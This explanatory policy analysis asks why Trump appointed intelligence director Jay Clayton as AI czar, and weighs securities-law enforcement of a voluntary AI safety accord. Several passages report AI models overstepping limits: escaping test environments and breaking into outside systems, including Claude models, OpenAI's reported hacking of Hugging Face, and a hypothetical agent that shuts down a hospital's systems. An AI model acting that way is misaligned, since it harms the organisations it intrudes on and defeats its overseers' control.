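This argument probably suited Trump well. Security can be a reason to slow down, if the main danger is the model itself, or to speed up, if the main danger is that a rival will develop it first. Amodei wanted more time to evaluate new models. Clayton accepted that AI was dangerous but still reached the same conclusion as Trump. That let Trump take public worries seriously without admitting that the people calling for a slowdown had a point, which was useful a few weeks before an election.

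Clayton gave the interview a day after Trump praised him, though, so if something he said had already influenced Trump, he must have said it at the July hearing, in other public remarks or in private. Lotz and Curi come closest to connecting the two men's views, because they mention Clayton's concern about AI's security threats in the same sentence as Trump's growing interest in him. A reader naturally takes the concern as a reason for the interest, and perhaps their sources meant it that way, but Lotz and Curi don't say so.

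After the appointment, Clayton talked about threats more concretely. On October 16 he told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities" and that AI magnified existing weaknesses in the country's digital systems, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026). He was commenting on a former OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, whom prosecutors accuse of putting a recording device in a conference room that an OpenAI executive used. Clayton said the case pointed to efforts to catch up with or overtake the United States in AI. He went further than the indictment, which charges the man with intercepting conversations, not with espionage.

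These later remarks show how Clayton understood his new job, but they are much weaker evidence of why Trump chose him, because an intelligence director discussing AI on television will almost inevitably bring up espionage.

### What an intelligence director can and cannot do

Congress created the DNI's office in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, after intelligence agencies failed to share what they knew before the September 11, 2001 attacks. The main provisions on the office are now in sections 3023 and 3024 of title 50 of the US Code. Section 3023 makes the DNI an adviser and coordinator and gives the DNI oversight of the National Intelligence Program, which funds most of the agencies' work. Section 3024 entitles the DNI to see the national intelligence that any federal agency collects, unless the president directs otherwise. It also lets the DNI set priorities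 for what the agencies collect and analyse.

The debate over slowing AI development depends partly on how close Chinese developers are to American ones and what they would do if the Americans paused. The intelligence agencies can investigate both questions with secret sources. As intelligence director, Clayton could order these assessments and set their priority, whereas a czar from the industry would have had to request them.

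Both jobs also require getting cooperation from people who report to somebody else. Most of the 18 intelligence agencies belong to other departments, such as the Pentagon, so a DNI spends a lot of time doing this, and an AI czar must do it with even less formal authority. However, Clayton had practised this as DNI for only two months, and he had also learned to deal with rival offices at SDNY and the SEC.

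The statute gives the DNI no power to write rules for private companies, fine them or stop them from releasing a model. The Commerce Department controls exports, the Federal Trade Commission polices unfair business practices, and the Justice Department prosecutes crimes. The DNI does coordinate the intelligence work of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), but does not run its criminal investigations. As a US attorney, Clayton could have brought charges against an AI company in Manhattan, but he lost that power when he became intelligence director.

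Clayton described some of these limits himself. He told Bennet and another Democratic senator, Ron Wyden, that giving the president legal advice was a job for the White House counsel and the attorney general, not the DNI. He also told Wyden that Section 702, the surveillance law Congress was fighting over that summer, allows the agencies to target only foreigners outside the United States.

Trump's choice of the DNI makes more sense if he wanted someone to watch China, warn of attacks and get several agencies to work together than if he wanted to control American AI companies, a job the office is poorly suited to.

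### Two jobs and then a third

Under Section 3023, the DNI may not also serve as director of the CIA or head of any other intelligence agency. The section also keeps the DNI's office outside the Executive Office of the President, the group of staff bodies that work directly for the White House. Neither rule appears to stop a DNI from leading a task force, because the first covers only other intelligence agencies and the second seems to govern only the office's place in government.

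In November Trump gave Clayton a third job as acting national cyber director, the official who coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy. He was to fill the post until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that Davies would assist him as a senior adviser in the meantime. A White House official told Isenstadt and Curi that Clayton had already worked closely with the cyber director's office, the National Security Council and the NSA as AI czar. If critics worry that Clayton has too little time, the administration can therefore reasonably reply that the jobs overlap and that the third is temporary. That reply is weaker for a DNI's other duties, such as Ukraine or the Middle East, where work on AI policy doesn't help.

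In June, OpenAI and other companies argued that a civilian agency should evaluate AI models instead of the NSA, and they wanted a larger role for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Horizon reports. They were objecting to the June order, when Clayton was still a prosecutor, but their objection also applies to some extent to an AI policy under an intelligence chief. Intelligence agencies classify much of their work, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a test was fair.

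There are decent answers to this. A public test of how well a model hacks could be a guide for hackers. The order requires officials to consult the Commerce Department's standards institute, which includes the centre, and to protect companies' confidential information. The centre had also completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to Goldman, so a civilian alternative already existed. Companies that dislike the NSA's process can legally decline to take part, though those hoping for government contracts may not feel very free to.

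Privacy campaigners criticized the security memorandum on other grounds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid only "lip service" to civil liberties while hurrying AI into intelligence and military work. The memorandum does forbid the agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and it holds their heads responsible for compliance. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how the agency heads act. Clayton has been one of them since August, so he has an interest in rapid adoption as well as a duty to restrain it.

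The hardest question is what happens when an intelligence official shapes domestic policy. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. By law, the intelligence a DNI provides should be objective and independent of political considerations, but a czar is supposed to promote the president's policy.

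Democrats had doubted Clayton's independence before he had any role in AI policy. Their questions in July were mostly about elections, and he tried to reassure them, according to The Record's *Trump's DNI pick grilled about election security, voter fraud* (2026). Bennet asked afterwards whether Clayton would correct a senior official who made false claims about foreign interference in elections. Clayton replied that he would make sure the president, policymakers and Congress received accurate intelligence, but he did not promise to correct anyone. He did tell Bennet that his public statements as DNI would "always reflect current IC [intelligence community] intelligence assessments". He is still DNI while serving as AI czar, so it is fair to hold him to that promise when he says on television that other countries would not join a pause.

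Data centres show how easily the two roles can overlap. In July, Cotton, the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman, asked Clayton whether China and other adversaries were probably trying to discourage Americans from building them. Clayton answered that he had not seen any intelligence on this but promised to direct the agencies to monitor agents of foreign propaganda. That is a legitimate task for the agencies, but many Americans oppose data centres for their own reasons, and Trump had as strong a political interest in the subject as Cotton did. A DNI who also has to sell AI to the public must be careful about which of these opponents he describes as a foreign threat.

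### How much Clayton's title reveals

Clayton's position as intelligence director is weak evidence that Trump regards AI as an intelligence problem. It would be stronger evidence if Clayton had been a career intelligence officer or had led the agencies for years. He had been a lawyer for most of his working life, then a financial regulator and a prosecutor, and he had been DNI for about nine weeks when Trump chose him.

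Clayton had some background in security. In his opening statement, he said that he had dealt with Chinese exploitation of American markets at the SEC and had testified before the House committee on China. He also thought he could improve the agencies' economic intelligence. If AI is above all an economic race with China, this background is more relevant than it first looks, and arguably more relevant than a career spent running agents abroad. But most of it would have been just as relevant if he had still been working in Manhattan instead of as intelligence director.

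Trump had also shown little attachment to the DNI's office. When he nominated Clayton in June, an unnamed official said the president still wanted Pulte to "wind down ODNI as much as possible" and leave Clayton a smaller organisation, according to Axios' *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* (2026). Gabbard had already abolished the Strategic Futures Group, whose work included assessing technology trends. When Bennet asked Clayton to bring it back, Clayton promised only to keep reviewing the office's effectiveness. If Trump had considered ODNI vital to winning the AI race, he would probably have protected that kind of work. Still, he could want a smaller staff and value the director's advice, and the official's remark was not about AI.

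The other members of the task force don't suggest an intelligence operation either. According to NPR, Trump named Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office; and Michael of the Pentagon. Only Michael comes from the security side of government. The groups Trump wanted the task force to consult cover a broad range of domestic issues and, apart from infrastructure providers, have little to do with a spy chief's work.

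Bessent's brief candidacy is better evidence for the security explanation. He had no intelligence post, but he had become prominent in AI policy largely because of Mythos. If Trump first considered Bessent, who had treated AI as a security threat, and then chose Clayton, who had publicly agreed with Bessent, perhaps Trump wanted somebody with that outlook, whatever their title. But both men also came to government from Wall Street, had Trump's confidence, and were unlikely to frighten investors.

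One way to judge whether Trump chose Clayton for himself or for his office is to imagine that the Senate had rejected Clayton in July, leaving him at SDNY and Pulte in charge of intelligence. It is hard to believe that Trump would have made Pulte AI czar just because he ran ODNI. Trump seems more likely to have turned to Clayton again, though that is by no means certain.

Clayton's third job, which Trump gave him in November, fits the security explanation because it again made him responsible for a threat to the country's computers. It fits the trust explanation at least as well. Isenstadt and Curi wrote that Trump had "increasingly turned to Clayton", and by then a series of outages and reported cyberattacks had made the subject more urgent than it was in early October. On November 22 Clayton told ABC that recent widespread outages were neither coordinated nor the work of a foreign state.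 A president could find that reassurance useful without believing that AI is mainly a matter for intelligence agencies.

Security was probably part of Clayton's appeal but not the main reason for the choice. The administration had treated AI as a security problem since April, and Clayton could talk about that problem without questioning Trump's refusal to slow down. His office may also have helped. A US attorney from Manhattan would have had little reason to attend a lunch about AI with the Speaker of the House, but an intelligence director with a list of AI tasks from the president had a good one. The reporter asked Trump about him after that lunch.

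## The case that Clayton was acceptable to rival camps in the administration

Clayton's inexperience with AI may have helped him. Trump's advisers had been arguing since the spring about how closely the government should watch AI companies, and several other candidates for czar had taken a side. Clayton was working in Manhattan for most of that time and had made no enemies in the argument.

### The two camps

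Two days after Trump announced the task force, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the group would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Treasury Secretary Bessent and White House chief of staff Wiles had worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight of AI companies. Former AI czar Sacks and Pentagon chief technology officer Michael were wary of anything that might slow the development of new models, and feared that new rules would protect the leading companies from competition.

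A company the size of Anthropic can afford lawyers and testers to comply with rules that a start-up cannot, so a sceptic may suspect a business strategy when its chief executive asks for a slowdown. Michael had more reason than most to be suspicious, because he had publicly represented the Pentagon in its fight with Anthropic earlier in the year. Bessent and Wiles had dealt with the company mainly over its Mythos model.

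The best-documented clash came in May, over the executive order on advanced models that Trump signed in June. Trump rejected an earlier version, which gave the government 90 days to test a model, because he thought it would stifle innovation. Press reports credited Sacks with persuading him to hold off, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by a legal institute critical of the administration. Sacks dropped his opposition after the period was cut to 30 days.

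Sacks had left the czar's post two months earlier. If the reports are right, he could still hold up an order that other advisers had spent weeks preparing, even without a White House job, because Trump listened to him. Any new czar would therefore need Sacks to at least tolerate the choice.

But the same episode suggests that the camps were closer than the word "fiercely" implies. Sacks accepted government testing once it was shorter, and the resulting order was voluntary. "Cabinet factions" is also loose, since Michael is an under secretary and Sacks was by then an outside adviser. Trump would have had less need for a neutral person to manage a smaller disagreement.

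### How the voluntary model review works

Bessent and Wiles encouraged oversight that includes the Commerce Department's voluntary model review, in which a company lets the government examine one of its top models. Curi's sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, most recently, Google had put models through the review by early October.

It is unclear how this review fits with the June order, which gives Commerce only a consulting role in the classified tests. Curi is probably describing work that grew out of Commerce's own AI standards centre. According to the Brennan Center, the agencies in charge of the classified tests might have struggled because the civilian cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed head, and the Treasury knew about threats to banks but not about AI risks in general.

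The Brennan Center also asked what would happen if the government and a developer still disagreed when the order's 30 days ran out. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, but it would risk legal and financial trouble. That trouble might resemble what happened on June 12, before the new tests could have started, when Commerce used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Companies that volunteer for Commerce's review therefore know that the department has other ways to restrict their products.

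Both camps could accept this arrangement because it let Bessent and Wiles look at new models without imposing a licensing system, which Sacks and Michael opposed. Clayton had no part in setting it up, so he came to the task force without a record of defending or attacking it.

### The candidates Trump passed over

Bessent was the best-known candidate. Three sources told Gold and Talcott on September 22 that he was emerging as a frontrunner, and Reuters' sources also called him the leading candidate, according to The News International's *Trump could tap Treasury Secretary Bessent as AI czar* (2026). He had just led talks with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the American side proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other about AI safety problems.

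In a social media post on September 25, Trump ended speculation that Scott Bessent would become AI czar. The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026) quotes him as writing that Bessent "doesn't want to" and was "doing such a great job at Treasury" that he should stay there.

The second reason looks odd in hindsight, because nine days later Trump made Clayton czar while keeping him as intelligence director, and he could presumably have let Bessent keep the Treasury too. Perhaps Trump still thought of the czar as a full-time job on September 25, when the plan was for a separate AI Force. Or Bessent's reluctance may have been the real reason and the compliment a courtesy. Sacks and Michael may have objected to Bessent, or Bessent may not have wanted to spend his time fighting them, but there is no sign of either in Trump's post or the reporting on it.

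Bessent's China diplomacy could also have counted against him. On September 29 Trump said he did not want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026), but he had already ruled Bessent out by then.

Bessent's candidacy counts against the compromise explanation, because a president looking for someone neutral would be unlikely to start with a leading member of one camp. But the sources who called Bessent the frontrunner were unnamed, and Trump's only known public comment about him as a candidate was that he wouldn't get the job.

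Reporters also named several less prominent candidates. Curi listed the first five below on September 21. Semafor's report on Bessent also mentioned Kupor and added Kratsios, according to a Substack note by Davis (2026), *Scott Bessent Emerges as Trump’s Possible AI Czar*.

- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, has a degree in public policy and was the first employee of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He was already in government and knew Silicon Valley, so on paper he fitted the job as Curi's sources described it better than Clayton did.
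- Sriram Krishnan had also worked at Andreessen Horowitz. He had argued Sacks's case inside the White House, which would have been a recommendation to Sacks and possibly not to Bessent. He no longer worked there.
- Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor and former Facebook executive, hosts a podcast with Sacks and others. Of the five he was probably the most exposed to the conflict-of-interest rules.
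- Sean Cairncross was the national cyber director, the post that Clayton took over on an acting basis in November. He had helped to handle the release of Mythos.
- Emil Michael would have been an easy choice if Trump had put the AI Force in the Pentagon. But his quarrel with Anthropic would have made it hard for him to deal with one of the most important AI companies.
- Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had led the administration's complaints about Chinese copying of American models. It is unclear why Trump passed over him.

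Sacks himself was unlikely to return, people close to him told Curi.

Krishnan, Palihapitiya and Michael were all close to Sacks or shared his views. If Trump had picked one of them, Bessent and Wiles would have had reason to feel they had lost, and Sacks could have felt the same if the choice had favored Bessent. Picking Clayton avoided both problems, which is a good argument that he was a compromise. However, the argument works almost as well for Cairncross, whom Curi did not place in either camp, so neutrality alone does not explain why Trump chose Clayton.

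### Who sits on the task force

News outlets disagreed about who would run the task force. Trump's post named Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor as leaders. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Clayton and Ferguson as its heads, while Curi calls Kupor a co-chair. Outlets also included people Trump had not listed as leaders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) includes Vice President Vance and Bessent, and Ruberry includes Sacks.

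The fullest account came from the Wall Street Journal, which had interviewed Clayton and cited the task force's charter. Reuters summarised it in the report that Dunya News carried:

| Role | People named |
|---|---|
| Chair | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence |
| Vice chairs | Andrew Ferguson, Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, Office of Personnel Management; Emil Michael, Pentagon |
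| Members | Vice President JD Vance; Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; Chief of Staff Susie Wiles |
| Outside advisers | David Sacks; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice |

This list resolves most of the differences. A chair and three vice chairs can be called four leaders, and "co-chair" is probably a loose term for vice chair. Ruberry may have shortened the list of leaders. Vance and Bessent belong to the group but do not run it, and Sacks advises it from outside.

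Trump wrote that the leaders would report to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and to Wiles, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). The group has some strange lines of authority. Wiles belongs to a group that reports to her. Michael is a vice chair, while Hegseth, his boss at the Pentagon, is an ordinary member. Clayton chairs a body that includes the vice president.

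Both camps got something. Michael has a leadership post and Sacks has an official way to give advice, while Bessent has a seat and Wiles receives the group's work. Several people whom reporters had named as possible czars also got roles, perhaps as consolation or just because they were the officials who worked on AI.

Ferguson is harder to assign to a camp. Stan reported that he had opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research non-profit, over AI agents that escaped from their testing environments. That could appeal to people who want more oversight, and also to people who distrust the biggest AI companies and would rather enforce old laws than write new ones.

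### Kupor's account of the group's purpose

Kupor explained the task force in more detail than anyone except Clayton. In his interview with Curi, he rejected the charge that the administration was inattentive. He argued that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and base regulations on it, because the technology would soon make those regulations obsolete and they would have unintended consequences.

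He described two obligations to the public: to show that AI is good and to take people's anxieties about it seriously. According to Kupor, Trump's instructions were to let nothing hold up innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe way forward. Kupor said the group did not intend to write a "Ph.D. dissertation" and that he would begin by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. He expected Clayton to monitor the intelligence agencies closely.

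Kupor acknowledged the divisions, saying that "there's nothing that's not political in this town" and that people had different views. But he also said that "there is no daylight between the president and anyone else" about the need to win. Both statements can be true, because officials who agree on winning the AI race can still disagree about how much testing a new model needs. However, Kupor was speaking two days after his own appointment and had reason to play down a quarrel. In the remarks Curi quoted, he did not explain why Clayton was in charge.

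Kupor's argument against fixed rules is close to Sacks's position, and his years in venture capital suggest a similar view. If he is an ally of Sacks and Michael, two of the three vice chairs lean against regulation. But Curi does not assign him to a camp, and his remarks about public anxiety would be acceptable to Bessent and Wiles.

### Whether neutrality decided the choice

No source, named or unnamed, seems to have told a reporter that Trump chose Clayton because both camps could accept him. Trump's remarks were about Clayton's character. Sources who described the job to Curi in September expected a spokesman with ties to Silicon Valley, which is nearly the opposite of a neutral figure.

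Curi's October article comes closest to testimony, with a sentence about an expectation that Clayton would bring cohesion to the group, much as he does with the intelligence agencies. Curi does not say who expected this. The article also appeared after the appointment, and it is about what Clayton might achieve, not why he was chosen.

The task force's mixed membership is stronger evidence, but mainly about the task force itself. Somebody evidently wanted both camps on it. With Bessent and Michael both members, it made sense to give the chair to a third person, and Clayton would have been a fairly natural choice. But if Trump settled on Clayton first and the White House filled the other places afterwards, the balance of the group is only weak evidence of why he was chosen.

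Clayton was good at making statements that both camps could accept. After the White House lunch on September 29, which Sacks and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also attended, he described a "consensus" that American leadership in AI was the most important thing for national security, according to Gulf News. Amodei talked that day about the need to "win safely". Clayton's statement didn't commit anyone to a particular amount of safety testing, so people in either camp had little reason to oppose it.

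Clayton may have been less neutral than he looked, since he had echoed Bessent's view of AI at his July hearing. Bessent, who had turned down the job, may have been glad to see it go to someone with a similar outlook, or may even have suggested him. If so, Clayton was one camp's candidate, and the other camp could tolerate him. But he firmly sided with Sacks and Michael on the question of a slowdown, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

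Being acceptable to rival camps was probably more a condition Clayton had to meet than a reason to pick him. Sacks had shown in May that he could stop something he disliked, and Wiles worked beside the president every day. A candidate either of them strongly opposed would have struggled, but a lack of strong opponents wouldn't have brought Clayton to Trump's attention.

### Whether a divided group can decide anything

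Clayton cannot overrule the people he leads. Ferguson runs an agency with its own legal powers, Bessent has duties under the June order, and Michael answers to Hegseth. The task force has no budget or statutory authority that Clayton could use to compel them. Any of them who lost an argument could also appeal to Trump, as Sacks did in May.

He may not need to overrule them, because the task force only makes recommendations to Trump, who makes the decisions. Trump had also removed some of the hardest questions in advance by rejecting a slowdown and arguing that more regulation was unnecessary. Sacks and the administration had already compromised on the remaining disputes, such as which agency tests a model and for how long.

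The early signs are consistent with a group that avoids its disagreements. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the members agreed at their first official meeting, on October 15, to commission a report on AI risks from a panel of outside advisers, a step that even a divided committee can nearly always agree on. Kupor's suggestion that different federal agencies might each regulate part of AI would also let everyone keep control of their own area. That could be sensible, since a bank regulator knows more about banks than an AI office would, but it could equally leave nobody responsible for a model that is dangerous in several fields at once.

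A more powerful chair might not have suited Trump. Bessent or Michael would have brought his own policy and allies to the job, and could have presented the president with a settled position. Clayton was more likely to present the competing views and let Trump choose.

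## The case that Trump wanted a regulator who works without new laws

Both camps could accept a policy in which AI companies policed themselves and the government used existing laws against those that did harm. Clayton's background suited this. He had run the SEC, which requires companies to be honest with investors and supervises industry bodies that discipline their own members. He then ran a prosecutor's office known for its fraud cases. Trump may have wanted somebody who could help hold AI companies to their promises without asking Congress for new laws.

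### What the companies signed

The promises are in the accord that Trump and leaders of six companies signed at the White House on September 29, formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Frontier" models are the most advanced ones. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Companies that train or deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

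1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and whether the model breaks into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
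4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They left open the possibility of Congress or regulators one day making the four layers mandatory.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed instead of Altman, who gave the keynote at the company's developer conference that day, according to Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* does not list Microsoft or Amazon among the signers, although both develop AI models and rent computing power to other AI companies.

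Three of the signers had recently admitted failures of the kind the first layer should catch. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). He seems to have meant that the executives had given their word in public. He also argued for self-policing on practical grounds, saying that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That argument is in tension with the accord's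 third layer, which relies on outsiders to inspect the models.

The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, so a signer that breaks it faces no automatic penalty. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, pointed out that the signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers would strike both words from a binding agreement, he wrote, because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The accord uses the firmer word "will" only where the companies promise to hold meetings.

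Martin's reading is mostly right, but one sentence in the accord is firmer than he acknowledges. The signers wrote that, whether or not the law requires the controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this." A lawyer suing one of the companies would probably start with that sentence, because it is a public statement of what they intend and could turn out to be false.

A company that broke its word might also anger the president, which can harm its business. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a security threat and restricted foreigners' access to two of its models, and it needed no accord to do either. But such measures depend on Trump's mood, and he could also use them against a company that had kept every promise.

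Trump talked about punishing misuse. He said he believed AI would do good, and when it didn't, "I believe we are going to nab them." Duball noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do this, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The omission may not have meant much, since five days later he put the commission's chairman, Ferguson, on the task force.

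### How an audit could lead to a lawsuit

Kupor and other officials had a more developed idea of enforcement. They believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to traditional government oversight, as Curi reported after interviewing Kupor. Curi did not quote them on the details, but the usual rules suggest how it would work:

1. A company tells the public and its investors that it has safety controls and that outsiders audit them.
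2. The auditor finds a serious weakness and writes it down.
3. The report goes to the board committee, so the directors can no longer say they did not know.
4. The directors must then have the weakness fixed, tell investors about it if it is important enough, or stay quiet while the company goes on reassuring people.
5. If they stay quiet and the truth comes out, the SEC can sue for fraud, investors can sue for their losses, and prosecutors can bring charges if somebody lied on purpose.

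The main legal tool is Rule 10b-5, a 1942 SEC rule against deceiving people who buy or sell shares. Investors who sue under it must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The statement must also be "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or losses.

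Suppose a listed AI company writes in its annual report in February that an independent auditor has confirmed its controls are "operating as intended". The auditor had warned the board committee in January that the system for monitoring the company's AI agents missed a third of test attacks. In April an agent escapes from a test, enters a hospital network and shuts down the appointment system for two days. The company tells only the hospital. In June a newspaper publishes the story and the auditor's warning, two large customers cancel their contracts, and the share price falls by 15%.

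Investors who bought shares between February and June would have a good case. The annual report was false, the January warning proves that the directors knew it, and the fall in the share price measures the loss. Google's parent company, Alphabet, faced a fairly similar case. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' personal data, and it kept quiet for months while Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, an appeals court let the main part of their case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

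### Where the claim fails

The claim in the hospital story depends on what the company said. If it had never mentioned its audits, there might be no claim, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5. The claim would also be weak if the company had said something vague, such as that it believes companies should have good controls.

Disclosing the danger would also protect the company. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public, warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Investors who buy shares after reading that would find it hard to claim they weren't warned. Securities law punishes companies for hiding a danger, but does much less to restrain those that disclose it and carry on.

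Materiality is a bigger obstacle, because it depends on what matters to investors, not on how badly other people suffer. If the hospital lost $3 million and no customers left, the incident would have little financial effect on a company worth $2 trillion, roughly the valuation Anthropic was aiming for, and might not move its share price. Even if the incident were material, the hospital and its patients would need some other law, because only people who bought or sold the company's shares can sue under Rule 10b-5.

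Private companies are another gap. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private when they signed the accord, so they had no public annual reports and no daily share price. The ban on fraud still covered them when they raised money. In 2018, under Clayton, the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with deceiving its investors. In April 2025, shortly before Clayton took over SDNY, prosecutors there charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping start-up, with falsely telling investors that its app ran on AI. But a private company has fewer investors than a public one, and many would rather protect their stake than sue.

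This gap should narrow as AI companies go public. But Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. The delay also means OpenAI will not yet face the stricter disclosure rules for public companies, under which the officials' theory would work best.

A class action filed after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, shows the limits of the theory. Duball writes that the plaintiffs relied on a California law against computer break-ins, and their claim did not depend on whether OpenAI had misled its investors.

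### What Clayton did at the SEC

Clayton's best-known experiment with old law concerned digital tokens. When he took over the SEC in May 2017, start-ups were raising large sums by selling tokens to the public, often without giving buyers the information that a seller of shares must provide. The SEC did not ask Congress for a new law. It relied on a Supreme Court decision from 1946 about Florida orange groves, under which a deal counts as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's work. In July 2017 the SEC concluded that some tokens met this test. Clayton told senators the following February, "I believe every ICO I've seen is a security." (An ICO, or initial coin offering, is a first sale of tokens.)

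The SEC brought the largest of these cases on December 22, 2020, the day before Clayton left. It sued Ripple, a private payments company, for raising more than $1.3 billion by selling a token called XRP without registering it. A judge ruled in 2023 that Ripple had broken the law when it sold XRP directly to institutions but not when it sold it on public exchanges. Ripple paid a $125 million penalty, and the case ended only in August 2025. Ishtiaque's (2026) *Who Is Jay Clayton?*, a profile for a cryptocurrency site, still identified Clayton by the lawsuit in its headline almost six years after the SEC sued.

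These cases show that a regulator can quickly apply an old law to a new technology. The SEC needed only two months under Clayton to state its position on tokens. But it can take a long time to find out whether such a position is right. The crypto industry complained of "regulation by enforcement", meaning that companies learned the rules only when the SEC sued them. AI companies could make the same complaint if prosecutors and judges had to work out the companies' duties one incident at a time.

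Clayton generally preferred broad disclosure principles to detailed lists of what companies must reveal. In February 2018 the SEC told companies in new guidance that existing rules required them to inform investors about important cybersecurity risks and incidents. Two months later Altaba, formerly Yahoo, agreed to pay $35 million for failing to tell investors about a huge data breach, the first penalty of its kind. Kupor and the other officials seem to have a similar approach in mind for AI.

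Under a later chairman, however, the SEC decided that guidance was not enough, and in 2023 it adopted a rule giving listed companies four business days to report a material cyber incident. Even that rule concerned attacks on a company's own systems, so it probably wouldn't cover an AI model that hacked somebody else.

Clayton's SEC also used a securities case to change how a company was run. In 2018 it sued Musk for tweeting that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. In the settlement, Musk gave up the chairmanship, and Tesla added independent directors and created a board committee to oversee his public statements. The accord, which Musk signed, relies on a similar committee for its fourth layer. Musk kept quarrelling with the SEC over his tweets for years after the settlement, so a board committee has limits when a company depends on one man.

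### A FINRA for AI

The SEC also supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that several people want to copy for AI. FINRA oversees roughly 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision.

Most brokers that deal with the public have to join FINRA, and their fees pay for it. FINRA writes rules for them, which the SEC can approve or reject. Its staff inspect firms and investigate complaints, and its own hearing panels decide whether a firm has broken a rule and can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in August that expulsion can shut a firm out of the securities industry. Cato also said that the government's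 control over FINRA had grown, and that the SEC, which once held its power in reserve, had become directly involved.

Clayton knew from experience that such bodies can be slow. After a sudden market crash in 2010, the SEC told the stock exchanges and FINRA to build a database of every order in the market. They missed the first deadline in November 2017. Clayton refused to support the extension they wanted, and in 2020 the SEC adopted rules that would cost them money if they missed more deadlines. The SEC could do this because the law gave it power over these organisations, but as AI czar Clayton has no such power over AI companies.

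Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal for an AI version on July 14, 2026. Companies would submit models for tests of dangerous abilities up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources, whose account Fortune (2026) repeated, said that Bessent had helped develop the plan and Wiles was looking at it. The SEC would oversee the new body.

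The idea also had supporters outside the administration. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Republican senator Dave McCormick among them. In September, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* in the Washington Examiner argued that members' fees could pay for expert testers, and that an industry body could update its tests as the technology changed.

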